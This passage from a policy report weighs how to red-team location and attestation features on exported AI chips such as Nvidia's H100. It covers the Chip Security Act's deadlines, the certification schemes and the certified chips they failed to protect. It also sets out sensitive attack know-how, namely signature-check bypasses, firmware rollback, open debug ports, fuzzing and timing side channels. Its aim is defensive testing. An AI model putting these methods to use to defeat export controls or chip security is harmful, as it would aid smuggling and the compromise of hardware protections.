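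A first programme should probably combine these arrangements. A civilian agency such as CAISI would be responsible for the claims and the budget, and would hire a commercial or national laboratory to do the bench work. It would press the vendor for a joint review of the parts that outsiders can't easily inspect. The contest should come last, once paid testers have removed the easy flaws, because bounties are a wasteful way to find bugs that a contractor could find in a week.

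CAISI, like BIS, answers to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have to defend the export rules if a test showed that they relied on a broken feature. Having an outside laboratory reproduce the main results and report them to Congress as well would make it harder to suppress bad results.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

On 9 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was in the last stages of the legislative process but was not yet law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 the day before. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, names the Act as one of three export-control measures in the bill. The bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in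 *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, who reported that the House could vote that week. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), and then needed final votes in both chambers.

A version that Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out in detail what the Commerce Department would have to do. Negotiators may have changed the wording since, so officials should take the actual duties from the December bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or from the law if it passes. Under the June version the deadlines would be:

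| Time after enactment | Commerce's task |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the security mechanisms it plans to propose, with their costs |
| 270 days | Publish proposed rules |
| One year | Issue a final rule and require a mechanism on exported AI chips |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess stronger mechanisms, including how people might defeat them |

The two-year assessment is the strongest legal basis for red-teaming. Commerce would have to examine how susceptible each method is to tampering and whether it might introduce new vulnerabilities. It would also have to estimate what an attacker would spend to defeat the protection at scale, which is close to the cost per chip in the formula above when N is large. The amendment doesn't require Commerce to have anyone attack a chip, name a laboratory or set aside money for tests. But Commerce would be guessing at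 the attacker's spending unless someone had tried the attack and recorded the hours spent and the chips broken.

Exporters would have to fit a mechanism within a year, but Commerce could wait two years before estimating the cost of defeating one, so chips could be on sale abroad for a year with a feature that nobody had seriously attacked. To influence the rules, a testing programme should aim to have its first results ready for the 210-day report.

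The deadlines have lengthened as the bill has progressed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, who writes as a layperson, points out that the May 2025 version gave 180 days for the first requirement and one year for the later assessment. Rehman considers the new periods far too long. Critics of the original took the opposite view. As CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains, they objected that major design changes take two to three years. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

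The duty to report problems has also been weakened. The March 2026 text that Rehman quotes called for a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. By June, the text said only that the rule "may include" this duty. If Commerce left it out, a location check could fail without anyone in government hearing about it, so testers should check that each alarm reaches the official who is supposed to act on it.

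The term "chip security mechanism" covers more than features of the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives amendment lists regular on-site audits, statements from trusted companies that they can account for all their chips, and location checks by timed messages. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Where it chose audits, a red team would have to attack the audit, for example by trying to pass off dead or borrowed chips as the missing ones. Rehman objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare if the dates are predictable.

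The amendment would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The earlier example of a chip that stops working after 30 days without a valid reply therefore goes beyond what the amendment would require. Under a law like this, the location check would mainly be an alarm, and the programme would test whether a diverted chip sets it off.

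Commerce would gain the power to require anyone involved in designing, making or selling the chips to supply the information it needs for a register of exported chips, including "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms". That might cover a description of how a location check works, but probably not source code or circuit designs.

### Getting hold of chips and designs

An agency can buy an accelerator and attack it without a new law, but the vendor owns the design files, which include the firmware source code, the code fixed in the chip at manufacture, and the circuit descriptions. The government needs the vendor's consent to see these files, which it could obtain through a purchase contract or make a condition of an export licence.

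Testers with the files find flaws faster. An engineer with the source code could probably have told Gu and colleagues in an afternoon which of the H100's processors handles attestation. The files also let testers examine parts of the design that they could otherwise reach only through a long and expensive attack.

However, a test with full access is a poor measure of what an outsider would have to spend on discovery, which is F in the cost formula. To measure that, a team has to start with a chip and public documents, as a smuggler would. The government can run both tests with one small team, which works without the files for a few months, records its hours, and then receives them. If the team finds a serious flaw in its first week with the source code, the government learns that the flaw exists and that a capable team had missed it for months. Because someone could steal the files or an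 employee could sell them, and the cost of an attack could then drop suddenly, a claim that a chip can resist a state attacker shouldn't rely much on secrecy.

Several kinds of test destroy chips, and the number of chips testers need depends on what they are measuring. A handful may be enough to show that an attack works at all, but testers have to repeat the attack many times to estimate how likely it is to ruin a chip. If they attack ten chips and ruin none, the true breakage rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 chips and no breakages, that limit falls to just under 10%. If each chip is worth $30,000, these limits correspond to expected losses of up to $7,800 and $2,900 per chip attacked.

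Testers can save money by practising on faulty boards, which often still have working security processors. They should buy the chips for the final trials through ordinary dealers, without telling the vendor which chips. Otherwise the vendor could supply specially prepared samples or its best ones.

Vendors have reason to worry about their trade secrets. The files that help testers would also help a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, and a government laboratory that collected them from every chipmaker would be an attractive target. Sensible precautions include keeping the files on machines with no outside connection, or having testers read them at the vendor's offices. A tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement with one company may also be unable to work on a rival's chip for some time, and few other people have the skills to do the work instead.

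Researchers need legal protection as well. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted software, including firmware. An exemption covers good-faith security research, but it is conditional and must be renewed every three years. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers, matters less for a chip on the tester's own bench than for the vendor's update and attestation servers, which a realistic attack might well involve. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith researchers, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

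A programme should give each tester written permission that names the chips, servers, methods and dates, and get the vendor to promise not to sue over work within those limits. Showing foreign testers unpublished technical details of a controlled chip can count as an export that needs a licence.

### Why foreign buyers may want their own testers

Certification by US agencies may reassure Washington but alarm customers in other countries. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be shut down remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips had any backdoor. The dispute widened in July 2026, when members of Congress moved to put the chip measures into the defence bill.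 Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

Beijing has its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, but friendly governments have doubts too. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because of concern about US control through its software. It also notes that European and Asian firms responded to the Clipper chip by advertising alternatives free of American government access. The June amendment would add to these suspicions, since its requirements apply to exported chips but not to those in the United States, and a foreign buyer could reasonably ask why.

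CSIS recommends that NIST lead an independent feasibility review, with industry and allies, before any mandate. Having NIST lead would help with standards, but it belongs to the same department as the export-control bureau, so a sceptical buyer would have more confidence in a laboratory it chose itself. Britain had roughly that arrangement in HCSEC.

The claims could be divided between testers, since each side would look hardest for the failures that would hurt it. American testers have the stronger motive to find out whether an owner can evade a location check. A laboratory in the Netherlands or Singapore has more reason to check that nobody can use the feature to disable an honest owner's chips or learn more than the chips' rough location. The foreign laboratory would need to choose which chips it tests and confirm that their firmware matches the source code it inspected.

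Each additional government with access to Nvidia's designs is another possible source of leaks, and Nvidia would have grounds to refuse some of them. American officials would also be reluctant to share a working method of evasion. They could withhold that method and still share everything about risks to a chip's owner, which is what a foreign buyer most needs to know.

### A first-year budget

Suppose CAISI sets up a pilot to test one accelerator model against two claims: that an owner cannot run unapproved firmware and cannot extract a device key. The prices below are assumptions to replace with real quotations, and the chip price is $30,000, as in the earlier example.

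| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | Five specialists and a manager at $350,000 each, including overheads | $2,100,000 |
| Server | One complete eight-GPU server | $350,000 |
| Chips for physical tests | 30 at $30,000 | $900,000 |
| Bench equipment | Tools for side-channel and fault-injection work | $250,000 |
| Specialist laboratory time | 60 days at $5,000, for opening and imaging chips | $300,000 |
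| Independent repeat | Two outside specialists for three months, at the core team's rate | $175,000 |
| Contest | $300,000 in prizes and $150,000 to run it | $450,000 |
| Legal work and secure storage | Contracts, permissions and protection of design files | $200,000 |
| Contingency | 15% of the above | $709,000 |
| **Total** | | **$5.4 million** |

The budget assumes that the agency already has a secure building, that the vendor provides design files for free, and that six suitable people are available. The last assumption may be the least safe. If hiring took six months, the agency would do better to spend most of the salary money on a contract with an existing laboratory.

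For comparison, CSIS estimates that a worldwide network of servers for location checks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Testing one chip model properly could therefore cost as much as a year of running the system that depends on it. That is still small compared with the value of the exports, since $5.4 million is the price of 180 chips.

A pilot without the physical tests would not need the 30 chips or the specialist laboratory, and would cost about $4.1 million. The team could then concentrate on firmware attacks that would work on every chip of the model. It should start with those in any case, because Commerce's first report would be due only seven months after the Chip Security Act became law. The team would have to put off testing the device-key claim until a second year.

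The full version would spend about $3.9 million on the main attack effort, counting the core team, hardware, equipment and laboratory time. That is well above the $1 million RAND allows for an OC3 operation, so the programme could make a fair attempt at imitating a criminal group that owns the chips. The budget and team would fall short of an OC4 operation, which has up to $10 million and 100 people, so if the six testers failed to extract a key, the agency could not claim that the chip would withstand an intelligence service.

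## What hardware security certification schemes do, and what they have missed

Existing certificates could save a testing programme some of this money. But a certificate covers particular claims about a particular version of a product, and researchers have extracted keys from several certified chips. Officials need to know how each scheme works before they accept a certificate in place of a test.

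### How a smart-card chip earns its certificate

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Its smart-card evaluations are among the hardest tests that commercial chips routinely face.

The process starts with a protection profile, a document that sets security requirements for a class of products. Several European chipmakers wrote the profile that most smart-card chips follow. It lists the threats a chip must withstand, including probing of its circuits, faults induced from outside the chip, secrets leaking through power use or emissions, misuse of leftover test functions, and predictable random numbers.

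The vendor then writes a security target, which applies those requirements to its own chip. It specifies the exact hardware and software under evaluation, the attacks they should resist, and the assumptions about how customers will use them. It serves much the same purpose as the security claims a government would write for a red team, except that the vendor writes it. The certificate doesn't cover anything the vendor leaves out of the target.

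Next the vendor hires an evaluation laboratory, which must hold a licence from a national scheme. The laboratory receives design documents, circuit layouts, source code and sample chips. Its staff repeat some of the vendor's tests. They also inspect the chip's design offices and factories, where a thief could steal keys or design files.

The vulnerability analysis is the part that most resembles red-teaming. Common Criteria has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the lowest level, evaluators mostly search public sources for known flaws and try the ones that might apply. At the highest, which is usual for smart-card chips, they look for new flaws with full knowledge of the design. They open the chip, fire lasers at it to cause errors, and record its power use and electromagnetic emissions while it handles its keys. The chip fails if an attack works and scores below a set threshold for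 attack potential, which measures the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment the attack needs. In Europe, chipmakers, laboratories and certifiers meet regularly to update the attacks that every smart-card evaluation must consider.

Finally, a national certifier such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI reviews the laboratory's report, asks for more work where it has doubts, and issues the certificate. The process often takes from six months to well over a year.

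Vendors usually advertise the evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7 and mainly reflects how much evidence the evaluators examined and how rigorously. A separate rating, the AVA_VAN level, indicates how strong an attacker the evaluators imitated, and it can differ between products with the same EAL.

The EU has replaced its members' national schemes with a single scheme, the EUCC, which has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) keeps the Common Criteria method but adds duties that continue after certification. A vendor who learns of a possible vulnerability must analyse its impact and report to the certification body. According to *EUCC*, a summary by the evaluation laboratory Applus+ Laboratories, certificates last at most five years unless a national authority approves an extension. The scheme has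 two assurance levels, "substantial" (AVA_VAN.1 and 2) and "high" (AVA_VAN.3 to 5).

The EUCC's rules on patches are the most relevant change for AI chips. Previously, a vendor that fixed a flaw in a certified product often had to choose between shipping the fix and keeping the certificate. The new rules let evaluators examine the vendor's patching procedure in advance, so the vendor can release some urgent fixes without first completing a full re-evaluation, though major changes still require one.

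### Four other kinds of scheme

Most other schemes are cheaper or faster than a smart-card evaluation, and most include less attack testing. The durations below are rough because they depend on the product and how well the vendor has prepared.

| Scheme | Who pays | Does anyone attack the product? | Usual time | What ends or limits the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria and EUCC, smart-card level | Vendor | Yes, including physically | Six months to over a year | Major changes; serious unfixed flaws; expiry, after five years under EUCC |
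| FIPS 140-3 | Vendor | Rarely; mostly set tests | 18 to 30 months | Changes to the listed versions; expiry after five years |
| PCI PTS | Vendor | Yes, including physically | Months | Unapproved changes; fixed expiry dates |
| PSA Certified and SESIP | Vendor | At the higher levels | Weeks to months | Changes to the certified version; expiry |
| OCP S.A.F.E. | Usually the vendor | Mostly code review; physical attacks only in the widest scope | Weeks to months | Any new firmware version |

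FIPS 140-3 is the standard that US and Canadian government agencies apply to products containing encryption. Level 1 requires correct, approved cryptography in ordinary production-quality parts. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or an opaque coating. Level 3 products must resist opening and erase their keys if someone opens a cover. Level 4 products must also detect intrusion from any direction and stay secure at abnormal voltages and temperatures.

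An accredited laboratory works through a fixed list of tests, and a joint US and Canadian office reviews its report. Celi, Calis and colleagues, in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, write that this office "validates third-party assertions" that a product meets the standard. The laboratory does some physical tests at the higher levels, but nobody has to devise a new attack. The standard has a section on side channels, but NIST introduced it without approved test metrics, so laboratories had nothing to measure a leak against.

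ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a validation can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. Government review used to cause much of the delay. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 products had completed the process by February 2024, though it had opened in 2022. The government responded by issuing interim certificates. atsec, a testing laboratory, notes that these lasted only two years and offered less assurance because reviewers had examined the products less rigorously.

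The queue has recently shrunk. Lawlor (2025) counted 236 products awaiting or undergoing government review in September 2025, estimated that about 15 people worked on the programme, and reported a goal of clearing the queue by mid-2026. Sec-certs, a research project, keeps daily copies of the official list. Its *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 281 products on 9 February and 195 on 25 August. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) was down to 181 on 26 November, and only 13 of the 173 products it displayed were waiting for a reviewer.

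Two server components illustrate the change. A security engine for Amazon's Nitro cards, which manage its cloud servers, entered the first stage of the queue in May 2025 and stayed there for 301 days, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. A security module from Nvidia's Vera processor entered in August 2026 and reached a reviewer in 26 days. The review itself can still take months. One software product was submitted on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*) and was still on NIST's list in late November.

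PCI PTS is the payment industry's scheme for terminals where customers type their PINs. Its laboratories try to open the terminal, defeat the sensors that should erase its keys, and plant devices that record PINs. This is closer to an export-control test than most certification, because terminals sit in shops where a criminal may have hours alone with one. The scheme also deals with ageing more directly than most, because approvals expire on fixed dates. Version 6 of the requirements, from 2020, limited firmware approvals to three years.

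PSA Certified and SESIP assess the small chips in connected devices such as door locks and sensors. At PSA Certified's first level, a laboratory checks the vendor's answers to a questionnaire. At the second, it spends roughly a month looking for software attacks, and at the third it also looks for physical attacks. SESIP has five levels, ranging from a vendor's self-assessment to an evaluation comparable to a smart card's. It also makes a component's certificate easy to reuse when assessing a product that contains the component. Both schemes set the amount of evaluation effort in advance, which keeps the price down but limits how much a pass can show about a chip's security.

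The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, runs the scheme that fits AI servers most closely, a firmware review called *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (S.A.F.E.). The 2023 framework requires a review of every production version of a device's firmware, and each public report identifies the version by a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. An official can therefore check whether the firmware on a particular chip has been reviewed.

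S.A.F.E. has no pass mark. Reviewers work almost entirely by reading source code. Scope 1 covers vulnerabilities in individual components, Scope 2 covers the boundaries between components, and only Scope 3 deals with physical attacks. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe a recent Scope 3 review in which their team disturbed a device's main chip to get past secure boot, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible. All three work for NCC Group, a security company that sells these reviews.

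The vendor chooses the reviewer from an approved list and decides whether to publish anything. It can also delay disclosing a flaw, or publishing the whole report, typically for up to 90 days while it prepares a fix. A missing report could therefore mean that nobody reviewed the firmware or that the vendor disliked the result. For a licence decision, a government could require the reviewer to send it the detailed report directly.

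In January 2026 the Open Compute Project (OCP) added S.O.L.I.D., a list of requirements. *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article promoting a company's evaluation service, explains that accelerators must block rollback to older firmware and have a root of trust protected against fault injection and side channels. If a device does not meet a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure.

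### What AI accelerators hold

Nvidia's H100 has a FIPS 140-3 Level 2 certificate, number 5446, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, Nvidia's consultant on the project. The laboratory listing for the H100 dates from 22 February 2024. Nvidia probably received the certificate around 28 July 2026, the date of the neighbouring certificate, number 5445. The process therefore took about 29 months, and by the end Nvidia had moved on to newer designs.

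This certificate is useful evidence that the H100 uses approved cryptography correctly. It doesn't settle either claim in the pilot programme's budget: that an owner cannot run unapproved firmware, and that an owner cannot extract a device key. The laboratory would have checked how the chip authenticates new firmware, but Level 2 didn't require it to glitch the chip's power supply or try to read a key out of the chip's fuses.

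Newer accelerators are harder to find on NIST's public lists. On 26 November 2026, its list of products under government review showed no Nvidia product. Two days later, NIST's *IUT List* (2026), which covers products still at the laboratory, showed no data-centre GPU from any company. Together, the two lists had nine hidden entries, so a vendor may be having such a GPU tested without disclosing it. The Vera module had disappeared from the public list by then, possibly because it had received its certificate or because Nvidia had asked for it to be hidden.

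Certificates are more common for the parts around the accelerator. In March, NIST (2026) validated Titan-BPN, a module from Google's family of security chips. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has sent two generations of iLO, its baseboard management controller, to a laboratory. Many of the products in the validation queue are storage drives. These certificates help with the attacks they cover, but the GPU in a server may be unexamined even when the parts around it are validated.

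Nvidia also has a Common Criteria certificate for software that keeps programs apart in cars. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (2026) records an evaluation at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.3, two steps below the usual level for smart cards. A buyer who heard only that "Nvidia has Common Criteria certification" could easily assume it covered the company's data-centre chips.

AMD was one of the first companies to try S.A.F.E. on an accelerator. It prototyped a short public audit of its MI300X GPU, according to a Microsoft post, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023). In February 2025 AMD disclosed three vulnerabilities in the firmware of the MI300X's management controller. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) rates one of them high and the other two medium. It isn't clear whether the audit covered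 that controller, which a buyer would have needed to know.

### Three failures in certified chips

In 2017 a team led from Masaryk University published ROCA, an attack on RSA keys generated by Infineon security chips. RSA is a widely used cryptographic method whose security depends on keeping two large prime numbers secret. To find primes quickly, Infineon's software considered only numbers with a special structure, which left far fewer possibilities than there should have been. In the shortest keys studied, each 256-bit prime had only about 99 bits of randomness.

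An attacker needed only the public key, which anyone could obtain. The researchers estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost at most $80 in rented computing, and a 2,048-bit key at most about $40,000. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

If an AI chip's identity key had the same flaw at the longer length, copying it would cost up to $40,000. Copying the identities of 2,400 smuggled chips would cost up to $96 million, so a smuggler would look for a cheaper method. But $40,000 would be a low price for a thief who needed only one key to impersonate a trusted server and receive a model's weights.

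Infineon's chips had passed high-level Common Criteria evaluations. The evaluators concentrated on whether an attacker could extract a key from the chip, and German certification reports routinely stated that the procedure did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. The software was secret, so outside mathematicians couldn't read it. The Brno group first noticed something odd when it generated large numbers of keys on cards and looked for patterns. A red team can do the same, without a laboratory, for any accelerator that generates its own keys. European certifiers have since extended their guidance on acceptable cryptography to cover how a chip generates primes.

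TPM-FAIL, a 2019 paper by Daniel Moghimi and colleagues, describes a timing flaw in two trusted platform modules (TPMs), security components that keep a computer's keys and sign reports about its state, much as an accelerator's security processor does. Each signature uses a secret number that should be new and unpredictable. A TPM built into Intel processors and a separate chip from STMicroelectronics took slightly different amounts of time to sign depending on that number. By timing many signatures, the researchers could work out the permanent key. They recovered the Intel TPM's key in 4 to 20 minutes with access to the computer, and a test server's key in about five hours over a fast network.

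The STMicroelectronics chip held a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 with additions. Its evaluation was supposed to cover side channels, but it missed an attack that needed only software and a clock. Intel issued a firmware update, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version that the researchers confirmed was resistant. I know of no rule in either scheme that changed because of the attack.

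EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published in 2024, exposed a similar weakness in Infineon chips. When the chips produced a signature, the time one calculation took depended on the secret number for that signature. Roche could detect the difference in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The attack required a few minutes with an opened device, about €11,000 of equipment, and some computing afterwards. It worked on YubiKey 5 security keys, which people use to log in to sensitive accounts.

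Nobody reported the flaw during 14 years and about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations, by Roche's count. No public account fully explains why. Part of the reason is probably that the same Infineon software went into many products, and evaluators of a new product can rely partly on earlier results. Infineon corrected the software, and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched to its own software, but owners could not update the keys they already had.

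Both timing flaws matter for AI chips because attestation also depends on signatures. A chip's owner can request thousands of signed reports and measure the timing of each signature, so testers should try this early, regardless of the chip's certifications.

These cases don't show how certified products fare in general. Adam Janovsky and colleagues, who work on sec-certs, used software to match Common Criteria certificates with entries in the US government's vulnerability database. They found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because researchers look harder at popular products and few outsiders have the equipment or permission to study smart-card chips. A short list of known flaws may partly reflect a lack of attention.

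### Why a GPU is a poor fit

A smart-card chip covers a few square millimetres and does a few jobs. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors on more than 800 square millimetres, several control processors and fast links to other chips. A laboratory could not examine all of it as closely as it examines a smart-card chip in any reasonable time, so it would have to limit the evaluation to the security functions.

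Firmware updates also complicate certification. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that owners who install Hopper server firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. Blocking old versions is good security, but if a certificate covered only 1.7.1, owners who updated would lose certified status and could not go back to the certified version. If a vendor released firmware every three months and an evaluation took a year, the certified version would be about four releases old when the certificate arrived.

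A government that required certified firmware could discourage security updates. It would do better to certify the parts that rarely change and have testers review the changes in each firmware release, as S.A.F.E. does.

### Certifying a small block instead

The usual answer is to put the most sensitive functions in a small block whose design many chips can reuse. The best-known example is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed together. The Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip* describes it as a reusable design for processors, GPUs and storage drives. Caliptra gives a chip its identity, measures the first code to run and signs reports about that code. S.O.L.I.D. lists it as the preferred root of trust, and independent reviewers have assessed it under S.A.F.E.

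This approach lets a laboratory examine a small block closely, and several vendors can benefit from the work. Outsiders can read the design, which they could not do with the software behind ROCA. The block also changes less often than a GPU's firmware, so a certificate would stay relevant for longer.

Sharing components also spreads their flaws. A second study by the sec-certs researchers found that at least a tenth of all Common Criteria products relied on just a dozen certified components. If a version of Caliptra had a flaw in its start-up code, every chip with that version would have the flaw, and no firmware update could change the code.

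Certifying the block also leaves much of the accelerator untested. Caliptra can accurately report which GPU firmware started, but that firmware may contain a flaw that lets an owner take control later. The block doesn't encrypt the links between GPUs or protect the host's driver. If a location check runs in ordinary firmware, Caliptra can help confirm which version is running, but not whether the check works.

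Even the Caliptra block's own security depends partly on the company that builds it into a chip. That company connects the power and clock signals, supplies a source of randomness, loads the secrets at the factory and decides who can open the debug ports. Two chips with identical Caliptra code can leak different amounts of information through their power use because their physical layouts differ. A review of the published design can't measure this leakage, so testers have to repeat side-channel and fault-injection tests on each finished chip.

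They also need evidence that the chip contains the published design. Britain's Huawei centre struggled to match source code with the software in use. Matching is harder for circuits, because nobody can recompile them and compare the results bit by bit. The vendor could let testers inspect the final layout files, and a specialist laboratory could then open a few commercially bought chips and compare selected areas with those files.

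## Testing firmware, secure boot and management controllers

Once somebody has found a firmware flaw, exploiting it can cost only a few dollars per chip, so the test plan starts with firmware. Testers need to know what code runs when the chip starts and what checks that code.

### How an H100 starts

Nvidia has not published a full account of how the H100 starts up. Gu and colleagues also drew on a forum post by an Nvidia engineer for this part of their reconstruction.

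Some boards have an external root of trust, a controller made by Microchip that sits outside the GPU. It checks the signature on the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The FSP's boot ROM, start-up code fixed in the silicon at manufacture, then checks the same firmware again. On boards without the Microchip controller, only the boot ROM checks the firmware.

The GPU System Processor (GSP) comes next. Its firmware consists of two files, a starter program and the larger main firmware, which Nvidia usually packages with the driver. The driver loads both into ordinary host memory and sends the FSP a message with the starter program's location, hashes, public keys and signature. The FSP copies the starter program, checks it and lets it run. The starter program then copies the main firmware into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.

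The host can change its own memory at any time, so if the FSP checked the file there before copying it, an attacker could swap the file between the two steps. Gu and colleagues describe the safe order, copying before checking, but they could not see inside the GPU, so a tester should attempt the swap.

| Component | What it checks at start-up | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| External root of trust, if present | The FSP's firmware | Forum post |
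| FSP | Its own firmware, then the GSP's starter program | Forum post and driver code |
| GSP | Its main firmware | Driver code |
| SEC2 | Not public | Forum post and patents |

The account is weakest for SEC2, the processor that appears to guard the chip's identity key. According to the forum post, the GSP starts SEC2, but outsiders can't observe this because it happens inside the GPU. The driver code suggests that, from the Blackwell generation onwards, SEC2 can start the GSP instead, so a test plan written for the H100 can't be reused unchanged for its successor. The government should ask Nvidia for the actual boot sequence and investigate any difference from the published reconstruction.

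### Listing the code and attacking the signature check

Testers should begin by listing every piece of code that can change, with its version, where it is stored, who signs it and which component checks the signature. Nvidia's firmware update guide is a good start for a DGX server. A list of the boards' flash chips would miss the GSP's firmware, which usually comes with the driver. Testers can check their list by reading out every flash chip before and after an update and looking for changes they can't explain.

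The simplest signature test is to alter one bit of a firmware file and check that the chip rejects it. Every product should pass, but a pass is little evidence that the chip would resist a capable attacker. Testers would learn more by establishing exactly which bytes the signature covers and what determines this coverage.

Supermicro, a large server maker, repeatedly got signature checking wrong in the firmware of its baseboard management controllers (BMCs). *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) explains that each firmware file contained a table listing the parts that the signature covered, and the controller relied on the table in the file it was checking. The signature remained valid even after researchers at the security company Binarly moved the genuine content into unused space, edited the table to match and put their own code where the controller would run it.

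Supermicro added checks, and Binarly bypassed them twice. On one model, the attack worked whether or not the hardware root-of-trust feature was on. Effective fixes arrived in January 2026, a year after the first disclosure. Finding the flaw required the firmware file, a board to test it on and the skill to reconstruct the checking code, though a reviewer with the source code could have found it sooner.

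A signature check can also fail because of flawed mathematics, as in AMD's microcode flaw, CVE-2024-56161. Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor executes instructions, and AMD's processors accept signed patches to it. A signature normally covers a short digest of a file, so the check is secure only if nobody can construct a second file with the same digest.

*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Google researchers who found a flaw in how AMD processors verify microcode patches. They explain that AMD computed each patch's digest with CMAC, a function meant for a different purpose. Anyone who knows the CMAC key can make a different patch with the same digest. Every processor needed the key to check patches, so extracting it from one chip would expose all the others that used it. The researchers found that the key from an old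 Zen 1 processor was an example printed in a NIST publication, and that AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4. With the key, they could forge patches that the processors accepted as AMD's.

The attack requires administrator rights on the machine, which a chip's owner or a cloud operator already has. AMD warns that malicious microcode could break the protection of virtual machines on server processors from the EPYC 7001 series to the 9005 series. The H100's protected mode depends on a protected virtual machine. Gu and colleagues ran their tests on a server with two EPYC 9634 processors, which belong to an affected series.

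Google's team had to work out the update process and extract the key without AMD's design documents. A cryptographer with those documents could have found the weakness by asking which digest function the chip used. This is a strong reason to include a short design review in the first month of testing, even if most of the team starts without the vendor's files.

### Old versions and open debug ports

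An outdated firmware version keeps its valid signature, so testers should try to install one by every available route, whether through the driver, the BMC or any recovery mode, or by rewriting the flash chip directly. Rewriting the flash matters most for export control, because the owner can remove the flash chip and take as long as they need to rewrite it. Restoring old flash contents won't help an attacker if the GPU records the oldest permitted version in its own fuses. If that record is in the flash, the attacker can restore it along with the old firmware.

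AMD's repair shows why such a test can matter. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a complete fix needs a start-up firmware update from the server's maker, and an operating-system update alone is not enough. Binarly (2025) warned that a documented method of rolling back microcode could return a repaired system to a vulnerable state. Cloud customers can check for AMD's fix in the attestation report, but nobody has to send such a report to an export-control office.

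Ivanov also checked whether Supermicro's older, vulnerable firmware would install on patched controllers. It did not, because the new code rejected the older files' layout. But Supermicro had kept the same signing key, so the old signatures remained valid. If a later release accepted the old layout again, the rollback attack could work again. Testers should therefore find out why an old version fails to install, and repeat the test after each major release.

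Testing debug access needs similar persistence. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) describes two widely used BMC chips with four built-in connections that let software on the host read and write the controller's memory. The chips ship with these connections open, and the firmware has to close them. Researchers published the problem in January 2019, but affected parts kept shipping for years.

For an AI chip, testers should try the debug ports on units bought from ordinary dealers, since engineering samples often have different settings. They should try again during start-up, after a failed update and in recovery mode, when the firmware that normally closes a port may not have run. They should also ask how the vendor's own engineers reopen a returned chip. If one password or signed file opens every chip of a model, its theft would give an attacker a reusable attack. (Using a voltage disturbance to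 reopen a port belongs with the physical tests.)

### Messages from the host

After start-up, the driver controls the GPU by sending it commands. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command on the channel between the driver and the GSP. An attacker might exploit any of them if the GSP's firmware mishandles an unexpected value. Testers look for such mistakes by fuzzing, or sending huge numbers of malformed or badly timed messages and watching for crashes or other odd behaviour. Parts of Nvidia's driver are open source, so testers can modify it to send almost any message.

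The host can also read and write some of the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that hold its settings. Gu and colleagues made about 4.2 million reads across one H100's register space. Only 1,042 returned a value other than zero in protected mode, compared with roughly 333,000 in ordinary mode. Outsiders don't know what most of these registers do.

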